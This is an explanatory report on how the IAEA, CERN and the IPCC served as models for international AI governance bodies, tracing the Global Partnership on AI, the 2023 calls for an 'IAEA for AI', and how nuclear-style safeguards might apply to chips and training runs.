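# Historical precedents behind the AI governance institutions of 2023 to 2025

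## What the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC do, and how to tell whether a precedent shaped an institution

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and shared practices through which states try to manage artificial intelligence, which companies build in a few countries and sell in most others. Until 2023 it was mostly statements of principle. Then chatbots such as ChatGPT drew the attention of heads of government, and politicians, scientists and company executives began to call for new international bodies. They often named the proposed body after an existing one, calling for an "IAEA for AI", after the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna; a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva; or an "IPCC for AI", after the panel that reports to governments on climate science.

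Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) described 2023 as a year of "high-level institutional analogies" and listed six bodies that people had invoked, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets air-traffic rules, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. In *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, an article for The Economist's preview of 2024, Ludwig Siegele picked out three templates: ICAO as a setter of standards, CERN as a "research outfit" and the IAEA as a "nuclear cop". He expected governments to decide during 2024 what kind of global body they wanted. Governments founded national testing institutes, held summits, commissioned a scientific report, wrote a voluntary code and a treaty, and created a panel at the United Nations, but they set up no body of the three kinds he described. Whether the older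 bodies influenced these newer ones depends on what the older bodies do, and the three invoked most often, the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC, do very different things.

### The IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature on 26 October 1956, and the agency came into being in 1957. The treaty needed eighteen ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the five countries that led the field: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

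In return for fuel, equipment or advice from the IAEA, a country promised not to use the project for any military purpose and accepted inspectors. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who handles the material, but only for projects that the agency assists and whatever else states ask it to monitor. Inspection therefore requires a country's consent, which most countries gave later, through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

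When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board tells the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's help and ask for its materials back, and on its recommendation the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The agency cannot impose sanctions, which are a matter for the Security Council, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains in its comparison of five security agreements. The paper uses Iran as its example. An opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, the agency inspected and found a violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after receiving the agency's report.

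Each IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year, but the Board does most of the governing. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 with regard to regional balance. The agency's regular operating budget for 2025 was €435.8 million. Members must pay dues on a scale that follows the UN's, but they do not always do so. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had assessed for 2025. In June 2026 the Director General warned the Board that he could cover operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid that year, according to the European Union's statement on the *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

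### CERN

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, builds and runs particle accelerators, which physicists use to study the smallest constituents of matter. It does not carry out inspections. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Lew Kowarski traces the idea to a message that the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, followed with a resolution in 1950, and in February 1952 European states agreed on a provisional council to plan the laboratory. Siegele writes that the staff began work that year in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen.

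The permanent treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), took effect in September 1954. It limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The text, as members amended it in 1971, also lists the machines the money is for and their energies. No state has to share information if it judges that doing so would harm its security.

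A Council runs CERN, and each member state has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs the agreement of all the existing ones. Dues follow national income, averaged over three years. In CERN's scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4 per cent, or about 252 million Swiss francs, which implies a total of roughly 1.23 billion. Estonia pays about 2 million and has the same vote as Germany. CERN has no authority over any other laboratory, but it can commit its members to very large machines over decades. In May 2026 the Council, by then made up of 25 states, asked the management to prepare a decision on a still larger accelerator and hopes to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics (*CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, 2026).

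### The IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research done by others. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed the step. Any country in the UN or the WMO can join, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* puts the membership at 195. Volunteer scientists read the published literature and write the reports. The first report appeared in 1990. According to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023), the General Assembly took note of it that year and decided to open negotiations on a climate treaty. That sequence is attractive to anyone who wants a treaty on another subject.

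The IPCC cannot compel anyone to act, and it avoids recommending policy. Its website describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Its authority comes from governments' part in producing its reports. They review the drafts alongside outside experts and approve each report's summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the science afterwards.

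The IPCC's reliance on agreement among governments can delay its decisions. Its governing principles commit members to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" (IPCC, 1998). If they fail on a procedural matter, the WMO's general regulations are supposed to settle it, but in practice the panel has kept seeking consensus, sometimes without success. At Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when the next reports should appear. Some wanted all three main volumes in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal in favour of publishing two of them later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. A resumed online session settled the 2027 budget on 4 December and postponed the timetable decision to March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but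 defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

The IPCC's budget is $11.7 million, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. That is less than a hundredth of CERN's, and it comes from voluntary contributions. The United States has given about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions to the panel but gave nothing in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, in a memorandum that the Federal Register published as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the IPCC but not the IAEA. American scientists still contribute because the panel's authors are volunteers. Fifty-five authors of the next reports work at institutions in the United States, and universities and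 philanthropies have raised money for their travel.

### Binding treaties, soft law and frontier AI

It was easy for the United States to leave the IPCC partly because membership isn't based on a treaty. The IAEA and CERN were set up by treaties, which bind states under international law once ratified. A member that wants to leave the IAEA must give formal notice and still owes that year's dues. An IPCC member can just stop attending, nominating authors and paying.

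A framework convention, a kind of binding treaty that matters particularly for AI, sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The best-known example is the climate treaty that followed the IPCC's first report. Soft law consists of rules that states or companies agree to follow without any legal obligation, such as the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies agreed in October 2023.

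Treaties are not necessarily the strongest of these. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its parties but has no formal inspection process, and Wasil and colleagues recount how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. Legal force and compliance checks are separate, so a new institution can copy an older one's legal force without copying its checks.

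Most of the AI bodies of 2023 to 2025 focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it two years later, so rules for frontier models cover different systems each year. The IAEA's founders had an easier task because they could define the material that worried them by its isotopes, such as plutonium-239.

### Three tests of influence

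A precedent is an earlier institution, treaty or practice that people use as a model for a new one. Three kinds of evidence help show whether a precedent shaped an institution. The founders may have *named* the precedent in documents or speeches. They may have *copied* it, giving the new body specific features of the old one that it would otherwise be unlikely to have. Or people and organisations that worked in or with the old body may have *carried* its practices into the new one by helping to design or run it.

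Naming is the weakest of the three. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversees a ban that took effect in 1997. Its designers modelled it on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note, and the likeness extends to how it works: inspectors who visit sites in member states, an executive council elected by a conference of all members, and help with peaceful chemistry as a reward for joining. A historian could make a good guess at the model from these features, even without the speeches from the negotiations. The name of a precedent is a much poorer guide to an institution's design. A politician who calls for an "IAEA for AI" may want inspectors, or may only want to convey that the danger is on a nuclear scale. When people invoke six different bodies in one year, as they did in 2023, most of those comparisons will not shape an institution.

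Copying is better evidence, but only when the feature is distinctive. The IAEA and CERN both take away a member's vote when its unpaid dues reach about two years' worth, and both can make an exception if the failure to pay is beyond the member's control. CERN's treaty came first, but the shared rule doesn't show that the IAEA's founders borrowed from it, because Article 19 of the 1945 UN Charter already contained the same rule in almost the same words. One vote per state, a director-general and an annual meeting are just as uninformative, since so many international bodies have them.

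The unusual features of each precedent are the ones to look for in a newer institution. The IAEA has inspectors with a right of access, a route from their reports to the Security Council, technical help in exchange for inspection, and guaranteed seats for technically advanced members. CERN has a single jointly owned laboratory, dues based on national income, and a duty to publish. The IPCC has volunteer authors who assess existing literature, governments as reviewers, and line-by-line approval. Founders who took one of these names but none of the features borrowed little beyond prestige. Even a real match needs to be checked against other explanations, because two groups of diplomats with the same problem can reach the same answer independently.

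Carrying a precedent into a new institution can leave traces even when the founders name no model, but it takes more than contact. In October 2023 Microsoft invited people who had studied or worked in the older institutions to a workshop at its headquarters, and Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former Director-General of CERN, wrote the chapter on CERN in the book that followed. That brought knowledge from CERN into a debate about AI, but it would count as carrying only if someone like him had then helped design a new body. The G7 came closer to carrying in March 2024, when it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to help monitor its code of conduct, because the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has spent decades collecting and comparing reports from them.

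### Timeline, 2023 to 2025

- May 2023: Japan launches the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7, which agrees its code of conduct for AI developers in October.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom founds the first national AI safety institute, and the United States announces its own.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva.
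- September 2024: The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opens its AI convention for signature.
- January 2025: Scientists under the chairmanship of Yoshua Bengio publish the first full International AI Safety Report.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

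## 2017 to 2022: the first attempts at an IPCC and a CERN for AI

Scientists and governments had already tried to act on two of the three comparisons before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers called for a CERN for AI from 2017 onwards but never got one. France and Canada set out in 2018 to create an IPCC for AI, but by the time it opened in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, it shared little with the IPCC beyond some wording.

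### Calls for a CERN for AI

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had recently sold an AI start-up to Uber, proposed a CERN for AI at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in June 2017. He pointed to CERN's thousands of researchers from more than 20 countries and suggested that AI might need "a model like that", according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) credits him with being the first to suggest the idea publicly.

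In an opinion article for The New York Times that July, Marcus called for an international mission, modelled on CERN, to teach machines to read. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the task. A machine that could really read would need advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and drawing inferences, and any one of these could occupy a laboratory for a lifetime. Company laboratories had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. OpenAI, one of the largest "open" efforts, had about 50 staff, while CERN had thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and tightly defined projects, and shared its results with the world.

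Marcus did not discuss the treaty, Council and dues that CERN depends on, or which governments might pay. His example also dated quickly. In 2017 no machine could reliably read at the level of a sixth grader, but the companies he thought too narrow to fix this went on to build language models that read far better. *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* (Marcus, 2023) renewed the call, this time for safety research. Marcus wrote that every large technology company was making some effort on safety, but that their combined work had not achieved much. He recalled that in 2017 he had been thinking about medicine, but the 2017 article mentions medicine only once, as one of the grander projects that would have to wait until machines had a working knowledge of the world.

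European researchers took up the idea in 2018. Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) launched the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) that June with a letter signed by 600 experts. They feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and losing its researchers to them. Slusallek called CERN "an excellent model of what we plan to achieve" in DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*.

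In *A European Vision for AI*, the founders, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, wrote that they liked how physics laboratories across Europe settle their research questions together and share a central facility. They also wanted a "trademark" as well known as CERN's. But they planned a looser structure with closer ties to industry, because AI had less need for a single experimental facility. Their central hub would have a large computer centre, robotics laboratories and support staff, but no permanent researchers. They deliberately left the organisation and financing for later.

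That concession weakened the case for pooling money. Most countries can't afford to build a particle accelerator alone, so their governments have a reason to pay into CERN for decades. A government that wanted more AI research in 2018 could fund its own universities, and Hoos and his co-founders noted that many European states were expanding national programmes.

By March 2019 CLAIRE had more than 250 research groups and institutes, according to Leiden University's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019). It became a non-profit association that represents its members, runs events and takes part in EU research programmes. CLAIRE still aims to make "AI made in Europe" as recognisable a brand as CERN. It was still calling on governments to create the laboratory in *CERN for AI*, a page on its website that lists articles up to October 2023. The European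 Union's later InvestAI programme also drew on the comparison with CERN.

### The International Panel on AI

The plan for an IPCC for AI had support from national leaders from the start. On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced a joint statement on AI. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) called for an "international study group" of experts from government, science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently, supported by "a small permanent structure".

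The statement does not mention the IPCC, but its drafters seem to have had the IPCC's rules in mind. They wanted the group to analyse "the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand AI. The IPCC's principles, as quoted in IPCC (2010), require it to assess "the scientific, technical and socio-economic information" relevant to climate change.

Macron told the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held in Paris that year, on 12 November 2018 that he would use France's G7 presidency in 2019 to "create an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" (*IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). He wanted the OECD to support the new body's work on innovation and UNESCO its work on ethics.

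Trudeau and ministers from both countries announced a mandate for the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence at a G7 conference that December. Under the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members" in order to "guide AI policy development". It would cover subjects including technical advances, the economy, human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity. The planned panel differed from the IPCC, which studies one problem and avoids recommending policy. Academics wanted something closer to the IPCC. According to the literature review *International AI Institutions*, Kemp and colleagues proposed a panel that would measure and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between.

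On 16 May 2019 the two governments published a draft declaration for the panel and named the others that had expressed interest: Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union. Every G7 member except the United States was now involved. The ministers expected to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). A Nature editorial that month, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), called for the panel to be supported and protected from undue influence. The leaders at Biarritz agreed only to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", according to the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020).

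### Why the United States resisted, and what changed

The Trump administration gave two reasons for staying out. It argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel*. It also feared that the new group would conflict with the OECD's AI framework, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020). The OECD, which included the United States, had just agreed on its own AI principles.

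Macron's announcement in October 2019 partly met the OECD objection. The OECD would host the secretariat, and centres in Paris and Montréal would support the experts, according to the launch release, which the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore reprinted as *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Negotiators also narrowed the partnership's scope. When the United States joined, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the Americans had insisted it would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body".

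In public the administration talked more about China. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from its newspaper article of 27 May 2020, accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to punish critics of its pandemic response, and presents the partnership as a way for democracies to shape the technology. It does not mention regulation. Concern about China probably wasn't enough to change the American position, though, because Kratsios had already warned about Chinese AI standards in a 2019 speech, as Bloomberg reported, while the United States was still refusing to join. The surviving documents support his account of the narrower scope. The 2018 mandate included guiding "AI policy development", whereas GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a revised version of the partnership's rules, limit it to applying existing principles "rather than" developing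 "high-level AI norms or policy". They also exclude national defence.

The launch has two dates because G7 technology ministers agreed to it on 28 May 2020 and fifteen founding members issued a joint statement on 15 June. The founding members were the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea.

### The Global Partnership on AI at work

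The founders set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they also asked the experts to look at how AI could help with Covid-19. The Montréal centre supported the first two groups, and the Paris centre the other two. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chaired the group on responsible AI, according to the news service Science Business's *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*.

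GPAI had 100 to 150 experts in total, each expected to contribute six to eight hours a month, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). That is about the work of four to eight full-time employees. The experts were unpaid and had to find their own travel funding.

Members funded the secretariat through voluntary contributions, split equally, so Slovenia's expected share was the same as the United States'. CERN's dues, by contrast, follow national income. Equal shares tend to limit a budget to what the smallest members will accept. The secretariat's budget did not cover the two centres or the experts' projects, which relied on separate contributions from members and others.

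The working groups produced reports, tools and datasets, and the experts together wrote an annual report. Governments chose the themes and approved the projects, but the experts alone were responsible for the results. Every publication had to carry a disclaimer about whose views it contained. Ministers "welcomed and discussed" the annual report and could issue recommendations based on it, but were not asked to agree on its text.

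| | IPCC | Panel planned in 2018 | Partnership, 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Assesses published research | Reports and assessments at members' request | Applied projects, plus an annual report |
| Policy | Neutral | "Guide AI policy development" | No development of norms or policy, no defence work |
| Membership | Any country in the UN or the WMO | Participants commit to shared values (draft declaration of 2019) | Countries that endorse the OECD's AI principles and win a two-thirds vote |
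| Experts | Volunteer scientists | Government experts, joined by science, industry and civil society | Unpaid individuals from science, industry, unions, civil society and the public sector |
| Governments' part in reports | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Left open | Choose themes and approve projects, but not the findings |
| Support | Two UN bodies as parents | "A small permanent structure" | OECD secretariat, centres in Paris and Montréal |

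The partnership's founders copied the IPCC's wording more closely than its procedures. Under the terms of reference, the partnership's assessments must be "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent" and cover the "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" needed to understand AI's effects, along with "options for adaptation and mitigation". Apart from a comma, the quoted phrases match the IPCC's description of its own role. Adaptation and mitigation are climate-policy terms for coping with a warmer world and cutting emissions. They make little sense for AI, which is clear evidence that the wording was copied. The founders did not adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval or its open membership. To join, China would have had to endorse principles that the founders described as democratic and win the founders' votes.

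In 2024 the partnership merged into the OECD's work on AI. Under the terms in the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), the partnership kept its name, and its members and the OECD's had an equal footing. The new body would follow the OECD's rules of procedure, including those for its budget, and could admit more countries only by consensus. The stated aims included "reducing costs and duplication". The Americans had worried about duplication before the partnership existed, and under its 2022 rules the partnership had invited the OECD into every working group partly to avoid it.

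### Which difficulties came back after 2023

Some of these difficulties were specific to the period. The panel's planners were not focused on a particular kind of AI system, so their mandate ranged from data privacy to cultural diversity. The pandemic then took up some of the experts' attention in the first year. After 2023, frontier models gave governments a narrower subject and strengthened the case for a shared laboratory with expensive equipment, which CLAIRE's founders had thought less necessary. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that staying at the cutting edge now took significant funding.

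The shortage of settled science came up again. Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC, but warned that it would have little research on advanced AI to draw on and would have to resist politicisation. Others doubted that the IPCC model suited AI at all. Roberts, quoted in the review *International AI Institutions*, pointed out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments had preceded the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, cited in the same review, noted that researchers often cannot get the data they need on digital technologies, whereas climate scientists have plenty.

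The United States was reluctant to join the partnership but did so in 2020, after assurances that the partnership would not make policy. The IPCC does not make policy either, but in January 2026 the United States ordered a US withdrawal from the panel.

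## 2023: the call for an IAEA for AI

Researchers had compared AI with nuclear energy for years before politicians did. *International AI Institutions* records that one of them, Nindler, proposed an enforcement agency whose mission would be "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity". The IAEA's Statute has the same phrase, but with "atomic energy" instead of "artificial intelligence". Few of the people who called for an IAEA for AI in 2023 followed the Statute so closely, and some did not mention inspectors.

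### Who asked for what

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should regulate AI first but that "to be effective we do need something global". He cited the IAEA as the precedent. He also said the United States had leverage because few companies make the specialised chips that train large models, and it has power over those companies (full exchange in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), he wanted an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licences.

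Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, asked for something like CERN to work on AI safety and mentioned his article in The Economist proposing an international agency. Senator Dick Durbin then called CERN the "International Arbiter of nuclear research", though he doubted the description was fair, and asked how an international body could gain authority over companies everywhere. Marcus replied that the question was "probably over my pay grade".

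Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human-level systems. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model and how they secured it. Tracking computing power and energy use might make this oversight workable. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries would then put them into law, and the agency would come last. The founders wanted the agency to deal with existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country. They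 exempted models below the threshold, including everything OpenAI sold at the time.

OpenAI called for inspections, but its text offered governments nothing comparable to the nuclear help that the IAEA gives in return for accepting them, and it did not say who would act against a country that refused inspection.

The British government was interested early. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of AI companies on 24 May, two days after OpenAI published its post, and they agreed to work with a new government taskforce that had £100 million in initial funding (UK Government, 2023). In June he took a three-part plan to Washington. Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* lists a summit in Britain that autumn, a global watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under the auspices of CERN. Only the summit went ahead. Sunak hoped to base the watchdog in London, according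 to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK*. Britain had an obvious national interest in hosting a regulator, and reports of the plan gave more detail about the watchdog's location than about its powers.

On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that he favoured an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". He added that only member states could create one, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. Five weeks later Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. There Guterres welcomed calls for a UN body inspired by the IAEA, the civil aviation organisation ICAO or the IPCC, according to the United Nations' *Guterres calls for AI 'that bridges divides', rather than pushing us apart*. The body would gather expertise for governments and support research on AI for development. ICAO leaves national regulators to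 apply its standards, so an agency modelled on it or on the IPCC would not need its own inspectors.

Others wanted enforcement. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for a treaty to create an International AI Safety Agency modeled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted an agency to approve every large training run and every deployment. Guest, a researcher, proposed on-site inspections and monitoring devices built into chips.

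### Four models and seven models

By the end of 2023 academics had begun to sort these proposals by what each body would do. In July, Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four institutions. One was the Commission on Frontier AI, their counterpart to the IPCC. An AI Safety Project would be a joint research effort similar to CERN. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to countries that could not afford to build it, much as Gavi does with vaccines. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly check compliance.

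Ho and colleagues ranked ways of checking compliance from least to most intrusive. The least intrusive is self-reporting, which countries do under the Paris climate agreement. Next come checks like those of ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Both check whether each country has adopted and enforced suitable regulations. Inspecting large data centres would be more intrusive still, and closest to what the IAEA does. They warned that it is harder to get governments to agree to more intrusive checks.

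In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models. Two of these, political agreement and emergency response, have no close counterpart among the four.

| Maas and Villalobos's model | Precedents | A proposal for AI | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Kemp and colleagues' panel to track and forecast AI | Commission on Frontier AI |
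| Political consensus and norms | OECD, G7, G20 | Marcus and Reuel's International Agency for AI | None |
| Coordination of regulation | ICAO, Financial Action Task Force | Trager and colleagues' body to certify countries | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement | IAEA, arms control treaties | OpenAI's authority for superintelligence | The same organisation, if it monitors compliance |
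| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board | None |
| Joint research | CERN, the fusion project ITER | Miotti's single secure facility for advanced AI | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits | Gavi, the IAEA's fuel bank | The Elders' plan to share gains with poorer countries | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The IAEA, or something it runs, appears under four of the seven models. It enforces restrictions, coordinates safety regulation, holds a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lose their supply, and operates an early-warning arrangement for nuclear accidents. Someone who asked for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023 could have meant any of these. The proposal that drew the most criticism was the one modeled on nuclear safeguards, the accounts and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted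 material to weapons.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards work much like a stock audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that holds any, then reports what enters and leaves. Plant operators measure their stock and periodically reconcile it with their records. Inspectors then weigh items, take samples for the agency's laboratory, and use seals and cameras to monitor what they have already checked.

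The inspectors compare the books with the measurements. The unexplained difference, or "material unaccounted for", is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock. The IAEA judges it against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture. (The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kg.)

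If a fuel plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 320 kg left. If inspectors measure 318 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. That gap is unremarkable if the typical measurement error (one standard deviation) is 2.5 kg. If they measure 312 kg, the gap is 8 kg, or 3.2 times the typical error. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one year in a thousand.

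The method works less well at larger plants. A large reprocessing plant may extract 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. A typical measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, so a missing 8 kg can't be distinguished from error. At such plants the agency balances the books more often and relies more on cameras and continuous monitoring.

When inspectors find a gap, they ask the state to account for it and may demand further access. A gap does not prove that anyone has built a weapon, but if the answers do not satisfy the inspectors, the agency can refer the matter to the Security Council.

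### The same steps applied to chips and training runs

The first steps work better for chips than for plutonium, because chips are solid objects with serial numbers and can be counted without measurement error. The auditors lack only an agreed significant quantity.

A threshold can be based on the amount of computation used to train a model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip that year, performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, a run of that size needs 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 8,000 for a year. An inspector looking for missing chips therefore also has to know how long they have been missing.

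Finding a loss on this scale is easy. If a company declares 100,000 chips and has moved 32,000 of them to a secret site, an auditor who asks to see ten chosen at random has a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips.

The audit cannot find chips that nobody declared. Nuclear safeguards had the same weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large enrichment programme in Iraq, where they had been visiting declared sites for years.

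Training runs are harder to check than chips. The same chips can train a model and run it for users, so an inspector can count every chip without learning what the chips have been used for. One proposed remedy is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with a training run the company hasn't reported, but it may also be busy with ordinary work.

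The thresholds also go out of date, unlike the IAEA's figure of 8 kg. Biden's figure lasted until Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the European Union's AI Act uses one ten times lower. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. To keep catching equally dangerous models, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more companies. Raising it to cover only the frontier would leave out models with older capabilities.

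Safeguards fail most clearly once training is over. Stealing plutonium leaves a gap in the stock, but a finished model is a file, and a thief can copy it without leaving anything missing from the accounts. Accounting can cover the machinery used to develop AI, but protecting the models themselves requires security.

Referral to the Security Council is also poorly suited to AI. The NPT requires comprehensive inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. An agency for frontier AI would have to begin with the United States and China, which host the leading developers, and both can veto any resolution against themselves.

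### Belfield's reply to the critics

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) says critics of the IAEA model usually argue that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of the atom in 1957, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. He replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, and that the IAEA is a success by most assessments.

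Belfield's most substantial answer concerns intangibility. Training a frontier model takes enormous, visible equipment, even if the finished model is intangible. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. He therefore compares training to uranium enrichment, which inspectors can watch while it happens.

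Belfield's International AI Agency would copy the IAEA's dual mandate, both promoting frontier AI and checking that companies develop it safely. At first, its monitors would only check whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Remote monitoring would follow, then trial visits to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could check only randomly chosen racks for signs that anyone had tampered with the monitoring devices.

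Belfield also supplies the incentive that OpenAI's post lacked. Under the NPT, a party may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to it. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement with the same rule for large quantities of the most advanced chips. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply the information for a basic register. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. The controls would affect almost no one else, since he estimates that they would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

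His plan answers the objection that AI gives inspectors nothing to count. It does less to address copied models, for which he relies on better security at the companies. He concedes that the scheme would be "much less motivating" if progress stopped depending on scale, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because China objects to American export controls and the allies fear espionage.

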